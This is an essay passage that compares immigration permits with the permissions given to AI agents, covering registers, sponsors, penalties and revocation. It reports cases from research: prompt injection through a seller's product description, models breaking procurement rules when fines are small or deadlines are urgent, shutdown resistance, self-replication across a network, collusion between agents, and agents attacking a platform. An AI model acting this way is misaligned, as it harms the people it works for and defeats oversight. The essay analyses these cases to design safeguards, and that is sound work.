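|---|---|
| The model, the agent's standing instructions or the software around the model | Repeats the tests |
| The agent has a new tool, wider access or permission to use helper agents | Approves the new powers and tests them together with the old ones |
| A safeguard has gone, such as human approval of large orders | Treats the agent as a new applicant |
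| A tool's description | Blocks the tool until somebody has read the new text |
| Ordinary memories, such as last week's deliveries | Nothing, apart from occasional spot checks |
| Memory that somebody may have tampered with | Stops the agent and restores an earlier copy |

The supplier can't see most of these changes, so it depends on the lab to report them. *AgentRiskBOM* would keep an agent's powers in a versioned record, which software can compare with the previous version before each release. The lab could send the supplier the current version number with each order. But even an honest lab may not know that the company hosting the model has altered it. If the company does announce a change, thousands of agents could be suspended at once, because under *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* a material change to a shared platform voids every profile that rests on it. Everyone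 involved would therefore have a reason to call the update minor.

Hostile text sets off almost none of these triggers. When a dishonest seller's product description leads the procurement agent to order a maintenance contract, the model, tools and credentials are still the ones the lab tested. The human equivalent would be a traveller who passes every interview, then reads a poster in the arrivals hall and starts working for whoever wrote it. Tests can show how often an agent follows such text, but they can't show whether it has just done so.

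A more promising repair is to leave a redirected agent with little to misuse. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a certificate, based on the user's request, that lapses at a set time, after a set number of exchanges or once the action is complete. If *t* is the present time, *T* the deadline, *k* the number of exchanges so far and *n* the most allowed, the certificate has expired when

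*t* > *T* or *k* > *n* or the action is complete.

Once the agent has ordered the pipette tips, it can no longer buy anything, whatever it reads next. Text it reads before placing the order can still do harm, so the certificate has to be narrow in scope as well as short-lived.

### Would a penalty deter an agent?

Much of border law works by threat. Officials can't follow visitors around, so they rely on people wanting to keep their jobs, stay with their families and come back another year. Shajari notes that concern for their careers and reputations also keeps employees from misconduct, and that agents don't inherently respond to either. Bucci and colleagues ask whether anyone can fire an AI agent, and whether it would care.

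Arbel and colleagues think incentives can still work on agents. When one approach to a task fails, an agent tries another, and when an old computer would slow it down, it moves the work elsewhere. A capable agent that knows a penalty would make its goal harder to reach should avoid that penalty, whether or not it feels fear or anything else. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an agent with property has something to lose, and suggests bank accounts that stop working when they are empty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) offers rough equivalents for other human penalties, with lower scores in place of fines and the loss of tools or network access in place of exclusion from a trade.

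*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. In its simulations, pairs of firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. Left alone, the firms often divided the market instead of competing. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. When a separate program monitored the market and enforced penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The setting favoured enforcement, though, because the agents were seeking profit in a closed market whose results were always visible to the program.

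Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested a situation closer to the lab's. They had twelve models act as a company's procurement agent, under a rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for toner, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%.

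Breaking the rule saved $2,400. If *q* is the chance of a fine and *F* its size, breaking the rule pays whenever

*q* × *F* < 2,400.

A $2,400 fine can't deter anyone who makes this calculation unless detection is certain. A $7,200 fine can if the chance of detection is above one in three. With that fine and a "likely" audit, Gemini went back to complying every time. So Gemini did respond to incentives, but it treated the small fine as the price of breaking the rule. People do this too. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study of day-care centres in which more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine.

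Other information in the prompt had effects just as large. Telling xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. But when the prompt stated the rule as a neutral fact, with the small fine, an employee's mention of an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so the percentages are rough, but chance can't explain changes this large.

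In some settings, penalties do nothing or make things worse. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which participants contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish those who give little. Punishment supports cooperation among people, but it produced no gain among language-model agents of any size. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose memes to post in a simulated market. When the agents' survival in the market depended on their earnings, every model chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. The threat of exclusion pushed the agents towards harm because it punished low earnings. They also kept choosing harmful memes at a high rate after moderators had removed one. This is only weak evidence that removal fails to deter them, because the agents most inclined to post harmful memes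 will also have the most memes removed.

Where penalties do work, they have to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything. Copies of an agent could resemble either pair. In tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being shut down did so more when the researchers told them no other copy existed. For models like these, losing one copy out of fifty may not matter much. Arbel and colleagues propose creating companies run by AI agents, which would give penalties a fixed target.

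Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, sees two more obstacles. Developers may be reluctant to build in penalties that lose them business, and it may become impossible to disable agents more capable than people. As an alternative, he considers agents that treat the law as binding whether or not anybody enforces it. Okamoto and colleagues' results give this some support, since several models obeyed a plain command better than the same command with a small fine attached. But Kolt warns that it is hard to distinguish an agent that accepts a duty from one that only behaves as if it does, and that agents tend to find ways around whatever test people use.

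Agents respond to incentives, but their response depends on the model, the wording and whether somebody is in a hurry, so incentives are too unreliable a basis for a permission system. The lab and the supplier would do better to penalize the people and companies behind an agent, who have money and reputations to lose. Bucci and colleagues expect a company whose agents often get "fired" to try to improve them. The lab and the supplier can also block forbidden actions before they happen. In the toner experiment, a few lines of code could have checked the chosen supplier against a list of certified ones and blocked every violation, whatever the fine or the deadline.

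### Nowhere to send it back to

Deportation works because a person is in one country at a time, and another country usually has to take them in. An agent can order tips in Leeds, read files in Ohio and book a courier in Lyon within the same second. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* points out that a single conversation with a model can jump between data centres on different continents. If a supplier bans the agent, it loses only that supplier. Bucci and colleagues add that a malicious owner can start a new agent that behaves the same way.

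A ban therefore has to follow the owner and reach other hosts. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that once somebody has verified a breach, each organisation that deals with the agent should restrict what the agent may do, in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing after the breach has been put right. It cites as a precedent a hunting band in which any member, even one of the lowest status, could sanction an offender in everyday dealings. Nobody knows whether signals of disapproval would change an agent's later conduct, but the restrictions would limit the damage either way.

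Shared bans also spread mistakes, much as one search of a police database in 2025 led to students like Bushireddy losing their records. A false report about the lab's agent could make every supplier block it within minutes, and a ban on the lab itself would also stop the agent that only tracks deliveries. Suppliers should therefore act on their own evidence at once but wait for evidence from others to be verified, unless the reported danger is serious.

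### A check on every request

In one respect, permits suit agents better than they suit people, because the supplier's server can check every request before carrying it out. The check can be fast. The accounting step in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system took 2.6 millionths of a second on one computer, though a version that survives crashes and covers several machines would be slower.

Checking every request makes up for much of deterrence's weakness. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that monitoring has to cover each transaction, and that reading an agent's explanations isn't enough. The explanation mentioned the rule in 96% of violations, but in the other 4% the agent recommended an uncertified supplier on price, quality or speed alone, and a supervisor reading only the explanation would have seen nothing wrong.

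Most people would find it intolerable if a country checked a visitor's every purchase and conversation. An agent has no private life, but checking everything it does can invade its principal's privacy. A competitor could learn what the lab is working on from a log of the lab's orders, and a personal assistant's log might reveal an illness or a divorce. For this reason, even a host that checks everything an agent does should limit the records it keeps.

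The check also has to happen where the action takes effect. In Shajari's design, any program can contain the check, as long as it guards the point where the change would happen. A spending limit in the agent's own software won't stop an agent that logs in to the supplier's site with the manager's password. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

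### How much has to change

Agents can change after vetting, and this difference requires the most redesign. A border permit doesn't record how its holder works, so designers have to add that record and rules on when it lapses. Even then, hostile text can redirect the agent between checks.

The second difference is that threats of punishment deter agents only weakly. Every condition now enforced by such a threat needs either software that can block the act or a person who will pay for the damage. For a condition like "buy only what the lab needs", the only option is a person who will pay.

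Copying is easier to fix, though it seems the strangest difference between agents and people. The limit can apply to the owner instead of the agent, and a supplier can already do this by counting orders per customer account. Counting gets difficult only when the total has to cover several companies that don't share their records.

The absence of territory requires the least new machinery, because a host can exclude an agent by refusing its requests and can notify others through existing revocation methods. The ability to check every action needs no repair, and it makes the other repairs easier where the agent cannot bypass the check.

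## Who issues the permit, and who answers for its holder?

When a supplier blocks the lab's procurement agent, the decision applies only to that supplier's site. A government's decision to admit a visitor covers the whole country, so hotels and shops don't each have to decide whether the visitor may be there. No single authority does this for an agent. The lab's agent has one permission from the university, one from each supplier and perhaps another from the company that hosts its model, and none of these organisations can overrule the others.

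### Many issuers

One supplier's approval therefore doesn't count with other suppliers. Countries have the same problem with each other's visas, and some have solved it by treaty. Companies can make similar agreements, but Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a private scheme can manage relations only between its members and the parties to a transaction. Someone whose medical records an agent leaks probably hasn't joined any such scheme.

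Separate agreements also multiply quickly. If 200 developers each need an agreement with each of 40 suppliers, that makes 8,000 agreements. A common register that everyone trusts would cut the number to 240, one for each developer and supplier.

Suppliers will also reach different decisions about the same agent. Often they should, since a seller of controlled chemicals has reason to be stricter than a seller of notebooks. The differences do harm when they come from missing information, for example when three suppliers know that the lab manager has left but a fourth doesn't and keeps taking orders in her name.

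Appealing is even harder when an agent is blocked. The students who lost their records in 2025 could sue the government, and judges could check its decisions against published regulations. If a supplier blocks the lab's agent by mistake, the university can complain to customer services, or sue if its contract promised access. If the supplier relied on a security company's blocklist, it may not know why the agent was listed.

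### Sponsors, employers and airlines

Governments make other people responsible for some of the checking, and penalise those who fail to do it. The United Kingdom uses three such groups.

| Who checks | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sponsor of a foreign worker | Keep records and tell the Home Office, usually within ten working days, if the worker doesn't start, leaves early or is absent without permission for more than ten working days in a row | Suspension or loss of the licence |
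| Any employer | Check a person's right to work before the job starts, and again before a time-limited permission runs out | Up to £45,000 for each illegal worker, or £60,000 for repeat breaches, at rates set in February 2024 |
| Airline or other carrier | Check that passengers have the documents they need before they travel | £2,000 for each passenger without them |

An employer who knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that a worker has no right to do the job also risks up to five years in prison. An employer who carried out the required check properly has a "statutory excuse" and pays no civil penalty if the worker turns out to have used a convincing forgery. Airlines have a similar defence when a false document looked genuine. Employers and airlines are responsible for following the procedure, but the government bears the risk that it fails.

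The sponsor's role is more demanding because it lasts as long as the job. It also makes the worker's permission to stay depend on the sponsor's conduct. If the Home Office revokes a company's licence, its sponsored workers usually have 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the UK, even if they did nothing wrong.

Private parties who are made to check permits can also end up refusing people they should accept. Landlords in England must check that tenants have a right to rent. A landlord with two suitable applicants can avoid trouble by choosing the one whose papers are easier to check. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the checks had led some landlords to discriminate against people without British passports, though it held that the scheme was lawful.

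### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, the directory for agents, also requires an organisation to name a sponsor when it creates an agent's identity. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, a sponsor can disable or delete the agent and change who else sponsors it. Microsoft expects sponsors to decide whether to renew, extend or remove the agent.

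An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. Extra sponsors help when one is on holiday, but a hundred may protect less well than one, because each can assume that another is watching.

Suppose the lab manager is her agent's only sponsor and retires on Friday. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes how the sponsorship automatically transfers to her manager, here the head of department. But according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, nobody receives an alert unless an administrator has set one up. The agent keeps all its permissions, and the head of department doesn't know he is now responsible for it.

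Another Microsoft page lists the transfer among the tasks that an administrator selects when building a workflow, so a university would be wise to test its own system before relying on the transfer to happen automatically. Microsoft has also introduced lifecycle policies that, according to Entra Diff, can require sponsors to reconfirm an agent periodically and can set a minimum number of sponsors.

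A safer default would make the agent's permission depend on somebody agreeing to sponsor it. The agent might keep working for two weeks after the manager leaves and then stop unless a successor has agreed. Stopping could delay an order of pipette tips, but somebody would then notice that the agent had no sponsor.

Another difference is that a British sponsor is an organisation with a government licence it can lose, while Microsoft's is usually an employee chosen by their organisation. University staff can call the sponsor when the agent misbehaves, but a supplier with an unpaid invoice will pursue the university and may never learn who the sponsor is.

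### Four designs for a register

Several legal scholars want a register that outsiders can consult. Hadfield would adapt company registration to agents. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration, with legal benefits for those who register. Arbel and colleagues would register companies run by AI, which they call A-corps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) sets out the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which connects a register to checks on individual actions.

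| Proposal | What goes on the register | Who is liable | How the agent loses its standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | The agent and an accountable person or business | Whoever the legislature chooses | The authorities revoke the registration, and businesses must then refuse the agent |
| Werbach | The agent, with more detail at higher levels | The deployer, with limited liability as a reward for registering | Mainly through claims after the harm, on the deployer or on a bond |
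| Arbel and colleagues | A company, its human owners and its digital keys | The company, and its owners in some cases | Key holders cancel an agent's token, or the law seizes the company's assets or dissolves it |
| AULA | The agent and the data it uses, tied to a person or company | The registered person or company, with losses divided by contract | A revocation cancels the agent's credentials and those of its helpers |

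A company must register an address where people can serve it with legal papers, so a customer it has cheated doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield proposes a similar public record for AI agents. A legislature could then make the user or the developer strictly liable (without proof of fault), or could let agents own property and be sued themselves. Businesses would have to verify an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers check the right to work. Revoking the registration would work as an "off-switch", because the agent would lose everyone it trades with.

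Werbach relies more on rewards. The basic level gives an agent only an identifier. The standard level also records facts such as what the agent does and who deploys it, and limits the deployer's liability in return. At the full level, the deployer also posts a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims, and accepts a procedure for disputes. Courts could remove this protection from anyone who abused it. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk, which would draw in more deployers without a government mandate.

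Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Some agents will lie about their identity, some customers prefer to deal anonymously, and others would rather not know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require registration for agents that act in public, and to penalise businesses that fail to check it. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care.

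In an A-corp, the AI system that holds the main key can give other systems tokens with narrower permissions. In the home wifi example, one copy of the agent might be allowed only to inspect the network settings, while another could spend up to $100. Anything these systems do with the company's credential counts as the company's act, even if they exceed their instructions. The owners normally risk only what they invested, but they can lose more if they underfunded the company, mixed its money with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing.

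The A-corp is also meant to settle which AI systems count as one agent. Systems that need the company's money and computing power have a reason to share control only with others that pursue the same goals, and a company that shares control carelessly will soon run out of money and computing power. The idea is ingenious, but it assumes that AI systems can recognise one another's goals and respond sensibly to the threat of losing money. In the toner experiment, the same model's response to a fine depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The link to human owners is the stronger part of the proposal because it doesn't depend on these assumptions.

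AULA goes furthest in controlling what an agent does. Each registration comes with legal terms that software can apply, and a program at each company checks an action against them before the agent takes it. Revoking an agent also automatically cancels the authority of any helpers it created.

*Law at the Speed of AI* also raises a legal problem that a technical shutdown doesn't solve. In common-law countries, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by its dealings with people who haven't heard that the authority has ended. If the university revokes its agent at 14:00 and a supplier unaware of this accepts an order from it at 14:05, the university may still have to pay. Under AULA, the supplier's software would receive the revocation and refuse the order, and the contract could state that an entry in the register counts as notice. Legislation would be needed to make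 the entry count as notice to people outside the contract.

The architecture is still largely a design, and *Law at the Speed of AI* lists empirical testing among its open questions.

### Who should keep the register?

*Law at the Speed of AI* accepts a register run by a government or by an operator the government accredits, provided that the operator is independent of the companies whose agents it lists and owes duties to a court or regulator. But Nooriam, the company that developed AULA's protocols, currently controls their specification and certification, so a government that replaced the register's software could still depend on Nooriam to certify the replacement. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that an independent standards body could take over, and it would be sensible for any government to require this before adopting the system.

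Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a lighter system, which came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Private registries would link each agent to a responsible person, and businesses could decide how much to check. The system would need no new law or public body, so it is the easiest of these designs to start, but businesses that prefer not to ask who is responsible for an agent could skip the check.

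No national register would cover an agent that deals with companies in several countries. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise each other's registrations that meet minimum standards, as they already recognise foreign companies, but concede that agreement would be slow. Until then, a large country could make registration a condition of access to its market, which would give developers elsewhere a reason to comply.

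### The cost of registering and being watched

Registration could be a greater burden for a student who runs one agent than for a company that runs a thousand. A fixed bond or legal fee that is trivial for a large developer may stop a small one. Werbach's levels partly address this, because a small developer could begin with an identifier and add the bond only if customers wanted it. Customers probably would want it for larger purchases, so the bond should rise with the harm an agent could do.

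Penalties on the businesses that check agents could harm small developers more than the fees. Suppose a supplier makes £3 profit on an order and would face a £45,000 fine for serving an unregistered agent. If detection were certain, it would lose money on average by serving any agent with more than a one in 15,000 chance of being unregistered. It might accept only agents from well-known companies, much as some landlords preferred tenants with British passports. A statutory excuse would largely remove this incentive, because a supplier would owe nothing if it had checked the register and been wrongly told that the agent was registered.

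Registers could also add to the privacy risk from agents' logs, because a register's operator might see every business's checks on an agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu would give agents pseudonymous identifiers that work like number plates. A supplier could see that somebody was responsible, but would have to ask the registry who it was. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details until someone obtained them through a legal process. AULA's public record would also leave out names.

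Pseudonyms protect owners' privacy from suppliers better than from the registry, which still knows who owns each agent. They also make it harder to enforce a limit on each owner. A cloud provider dealing with fifty pseudonyms can't tell that one researcher runs all fifty agents. The registry could confirm that the agents share an owner without naming her, but only if the designers plan for this from the start.

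### Platforms that control the door

Large platforms already decide which agents may use their services, and some also sell their own. A marketplace could cite security whenever it turned away a rival's shopping agent. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, warned in Tech Policy Press (2026) that agents could let platforms control what people do online as well as what they see. She also thinks independent agents could weaken the platforms by finding better deals and avoiding manipulative designs.

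A bill in the US Senate is meant to protect such agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, on the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). His June draft would make large platforms admit other companies' agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). In return, agents would need their users' specific, revocable consent before passing authority to anyone else. The Federal Trade Commission could deregister companies whose agents repeatedly broke the rules. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

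The draft counts a platform as large only if it has at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026). The lab's suppliers would be far below that. A duty of fair access also needs a way to challenge a refusal, because "security" can be a real reason or an excuse. At the least, a refused agent's owner should be told why and be able to ask someone outside the platform to review the decision.

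### Agents that never register

The agents that most need an owner may be the least likely to register one. In an August essay that Broughel discusses, Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson call an agent "untethered" if nobody can trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. An agent could become untethered by accident, when the person who set it up dies. They compare such an agent to a ship without a nationality, which ports may refuse. Companies that sell computing power or move money would face liability for dealing with an agent that had no registration or capital.

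One objection is that governments can misuse this kind of pressure. From 2013, the US Justice Department's Operation Choke Point pushed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel replies that the faults were the choice of targets and the use of bank supervisors instead of legislation. A public law against serving untraceable agents would avoid both, although a later government could still widen it.

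Evasion is a harder problem, because an agent can run on private hardware, use stolen credentials or pay in cryptocurrency. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an Anthropic test in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into. An agent that takes over computers this way doesn't need to buy computing power from a company.

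Broughel answers that false identities and shell companies also defeat some bank checks, but nobody abandons the checks for that reason. He would judge the rules by whether they improve behaviour overall. By that standard, registration is worth having for the many agents that need ordinary payments and services. It would do little against a capable agent that no longer needs them.

### Does the law already name someone?

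Some lawyers think existing law needs only adjustment. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Maarten Herbosch's argument that courts could, for example, treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. A reader of the article by Hadfield and colleagues points to Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, which gives a provider's duties to a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system or substantially modifies one. The reader concedes that this covers only high-risk systems and doesn't help one agent identify another.

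California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack partly supports their view. Once investigators had traced the agents, the state could sue OpenAI in the ordinary courts without an agent register. But a law that makes the deployer responsible doesn't help a victim identify the deployer, and whoever is behind the next attack may have hidden their identity.

Existing rules might also let a company reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. *Law at the Speed of AI* draws on Noam Kolt's observation that a principal's liability can depend on how much control it has over its agent. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. A register can't show how to divide liability, but it would help a court identify the parties who might be liable. Kolt (2026) argues that agents need both new legal rules and new technical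 systems.

Making the agent itself a legal person would add another possible defendant. President Javier Milei has proposed such a law in Argentina, and a proposal in Delaware would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu doubt that this is necessary and warn that people could use such companies to escape liability. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the owners of an underfunded A-corp liable, but a victim might need years of litigation first. Compulsory insurance or a bond would be a better safeguard, because the money would be set aside before any accident.

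A public register would add little for the lab's orders, because the supplier already has a customer account, an address and a contract with the university. Registration matters more when an agent harms a stranger, or when a business meets an agent whose owner it has never dealt with. Governments could therefore begin by registering agents that move large sums, drive vehicles or rent computing power, and let suppliers keep track of agents that place small orders, such as for pipette tips.

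## Should time and good conduct make a permission harder to withdraw?

An agent that has placed orders for five years without a complaint has a record that a newly registered agent lacks. Immigration law often makes a person's permission harder to withdraw the longer they have lived in the country, and five years can make a large difference.

### Five years in the European Union

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2003/109/EC* (2003) requires member states to grant long-term resident status to people from outside the Union who have lived in the country legally and continuously for five years. Trips abroad don't interrupt the five years if each is shorter than six months and they total no more than ten months. Applicants also need a steady income and health insurance, and a country may set integration conditions, such as a language test.

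The Directive doesn't apply to students or seasonal workers, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Non-EU nationals*. A student who moves to a work permit can count at most half of the years spent studying, so four years at university and three in a job count as five years of residence.

The status is permanent. The card that proves it lasts at least five years and renews automatically, and a resident whose card expires keeps the status.

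A resident can lose long-term status if they obtained it by fraud, spend twelve months in a row outside the EU, or are expelled. A government can expel only someone who is "an actual and sufficiently serious threat" to public policy or public security, and never for economic reasons. It must first consider how long the person has lived there, their age, their links with each country and the consequences for their family. Suppose a welder loses his job in a recession. In his third year of residence, he may have to leave if he can't find another, but once he has long-term status, the government can't expel him for being out of work.

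The Council of the European Union wrote in the Directive's preamble that continuous legal residence shows a person has "put down roots". *Earned Settlement*, by ILPA, an association of British immigration lawyers, says that under an older European treaty, members including the UK should not expel one another's nationals after ten years' lawful residence except for national security or particularly serious offences.

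### Reasons, a hearing and an appeal

Long-term residents also get a fairer procedure. A government that withdraws the status must give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision and by when. The resident can go to court, with legal aid on the same terms as a citizen.

The Directive doesn't require a hearing before the decision. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, largely fills this gap. Under Article 13, a foreigner who is lawfully in a country may argue against expulsion and have the case reviewed, unless compelling reasons of national security prevent it. This protects recent arrivals as well as long-term residents.

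The three protections guard against different mistakes. Reasons let the person see which fact the official relied on, and a hearing lets them correct it before the decision harms them. An appeal puts the case before someone with no stake in defending the first decision. Bushireddy, the student whose record ICE ended after a dismissed shoplifting charge, had no usable reasons and no hearing, and the court's ruling came eleven months later.

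### Why time might count

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer attacked the guest-worker programmes of countries such as West Germany and Switzerland. These programmes brought in foreigners for exhausting or dangerous jobs, usually tied them to one employer, and sent them home when their visas ran out. Walzer compared the workers with the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners who worked and fought for the city but had no say in governing it. He called the citizens who ruled such people "citizen-tyrants".

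Walzer thought that guest workers need a continuing say in the rules they live under, even though they agreed to the terms. He thought agreeing once was enough for a market transaction but not for political rule, because a government keeps changing the rules. Pomona College's *Who Is a Member?* summarises his conclusion that a country must offer guest workers full membership. His argument applies as soon as a country starts to govern someone who lives there, so it doesn't depend much on time.

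The political theorist Joseph Carens argues that people become members of a society by living in it over time, even if they settled without permission. Opinio Juris' *Amnesty for Undocumented Immigrants* (2009) quotes his proposal that unauthorised migrants should gain a right to legal status after a fixed period, "such as five to seven years". In *Joseph H. Carens Responds*, he restated his central claim that the lack of authorisation becomes morally irrelevant over time.

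Gerald Neuman objected that Carens uses length of residence as a proxy for a person's ties to a country. One person may know almost nobody after ten years, while another marries and starts a business within two. Carens thinks it would be presumptuous for officials to judge how deeply someone belongs. Linda Bosniak argued that everyone in a state's territory is entitled to basic security, so protection from deportation shouldn't depend on length of stay. Peter Schuck supported amnesty for long-settled migrants with a clean record and a work history.

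Neuman is right that time is a crude measure of belonging. But it is easy to check, and it spares people an official inquiry into their friendships.

Britain is moving away from time as the main test for settlement, the right to live in the country permanently. Home Secretary Mahmood told Parliament in *Earned settlement* (2026) that settlement should depend on contribution rather than "time served". The usual wait will rise from five years to ten. It will stay at five for doctors, nurses, teachers and people who earn over £50,000, and fall to three for those who earn over £125,000. Anyone who breaches immigration rules will wait twenty years. Nobody will qualify through residence alone, according to the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026). Right to Remain expects the first new rules to start in January 2027 (*Making sense of the government’s earned settlement plans*, 2026).

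This policy combines predicting how people will behave with rewarding them for contributing. A past breach may be evidence of future behaviour. The shorter wait for high earners is a reward, since a salary of £125,000 is mainly evidence of how much tax somebody will pay and doesn't show that they are less likely to break the rules.

### The price of security

A country may admit fewer people if it makes them harder to remove. In *The Price of Rights* (2013), the economist Martin Ruhs compared more than 100 labour immigration programmes in 46 high- and middle-income countries, using the rules in force in 2009. He scored each programme on how open it was to new workers and on the legal rights it gave them.

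Ruhs found that programmes for highly skilled workers tended to be more open and to give more rights. Among other programmes, mainly in the richest countries, the more open ones tended to restrict some rights, especially social rights such as access to benefits. He concluded that insisting on full equality could shut out poor workers who would gain a great deal from a job abroad. He would allow countries to restrict a few rights for a limited time.

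A comparison of rules in a single year can't show that giving migrants more rights causes countries to admit fewer of them, and migrants may not have in practice the rights they have in law. Better evidence of cause comes from the United Arab Emirates, where firms wanted fewer recruits from abroad once migrants could change employers more easily.

Defenders of temporary programmes add that many migrants don't want to settle. Someone who wants to work abroad for two years, build a house and go home can do so without permanent residence. If voters won't accept more permanent immigrants, the alternative to a temporary job abroad may be no job abroad. A programme can protect its workers in other ways, such as by letting them change employers.

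This defence is good for short stays but weakens as they grow longer. After a worker has renewed a "temporary" permit for twelve years and raised children in the country, it is hard to argue that her life is elsewhere.

### Which of these arguments apply to agents?

Walzer's argument doesn't apply to the procurement agent. The agent follows the supplier's rules, but it isn't a resident with a claim to help write them.

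Carens's argument fails too, because placing a thousand orders doesn't make an agent a member of anything. It also isn't clear how to count an agent's years, since a copy started this morning can have the same memory as an agent that has run since 2021. In software, long residence can also be a warning sign. Some companies may have had forgotten connections with Drift, and a connection like that is no safer after going unnoticed for two years.

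Ruhs's trade-off carries over best, because it depends on the host's costs and not on anything about the migrant's life. Suppose a supplier expects to earn £*b* a year from a customer's agent. Let *p* be the chance that the agent goes wrong during the year, *h* the harm it then does each day and *d* the number of days the supplier needs to remove it. Admitting the agent pays only if

*b* > *p* × *h* × *d*.

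With *b* at £300, *p* at 1% and *h* at £500, the expected loss is £5 if the supplier can remove the agent within a day. If the supplier had to give 90 days' notice, it would be £450, and refusing the agent would be better. These numbers are invented, but easy removal probably makes suppliers more willing to accept unfamiliar agents. With people, we have to weigh this benefit against the harm that insecurity does to the migrant. Insecurity does no such harm to agents, unless they have interests of their own.

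Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can fare well or badly. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that leading theories of mind and welfare, taken together, imply that some existing systems can, perhaps even without being conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would make it unlikely in ordinary software. Arbel and colleagues, who include Goldstein, separate the moral question from their practical case for legal penalties on AIs.

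Even if agents have interests, these may not grow with time. An agent that wants its task to succeed would be worse off if a supplier blocked it halfway through, but this would be as true on its first day as in its fifth year.

### What the people behind an agent are owed

Withdrawing an agent's permission can disrupt the plans of people who depend on the agent. A blind man might use an agent to operate his bank's website. If the bank blocks the agent, he may lose practical access to his money.

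Sudden rule changes harm people even when they lose nothing immediately. British ministers took a year to finalise their plans for earned settlement, and in November the chair of the Home Affairs Committee complained that many migrants had been unable to make major life decisions (*Routes to Settlement*, 2026). A university deciding whether to rebuild its purchasing around an AI agent would face a smaller version of this problem if suppliers could change their terms overnight.

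How much people depend on the agent matters here, and time is a poor measure of that. A lab that dismissed its purchasing clerk three months ago may depend on its agent more than one that has run an agent alongside a clerk for three years. This resembles Neuman's objection to Carens, but it is harder to answer for agents, because asking a lab how it would buy enzymes without its agent is much less intrusive than asking a migrant who her friends are.

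For most business customers, a contract can settle the terms. Walzer accepted one-off consent for market transactions. But many customers just accept a standard form, so a legal minimum is useful. A 2019 EU regulation required online platforms to give business sellers reasons for a suspension and, in most cases, 30 days' notice before closing an account. Larger platforms also had to provide a way to complain. The regulation wouldn't have covered the lab, which is a buyer, but similar terms would suit agents.

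The right amount of notice depends on why the host is withdrawing access.

| Reason for withdrawal | Notice to the agent's principal | Right to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The host is changing its systems or terms | At least 30 days | Can ask for more time if no substitute exists |
| The agent keeps making mistakes | A few days, with lower limits at once | Can see the faulty requests and ask for a new test |
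| Somebody may have stolen the token | None | Gets reasons the same day and a quick review by a person |

In the third case, the hearing has to come after the decision, because a warning would give the thief time to act. If only a box of pipette tips is at stake, a review by a colleague of whoever blocked the agent is enough. A bank should offer an appeal to someone outside the bank, since its customer may have no other way to pay the rent.

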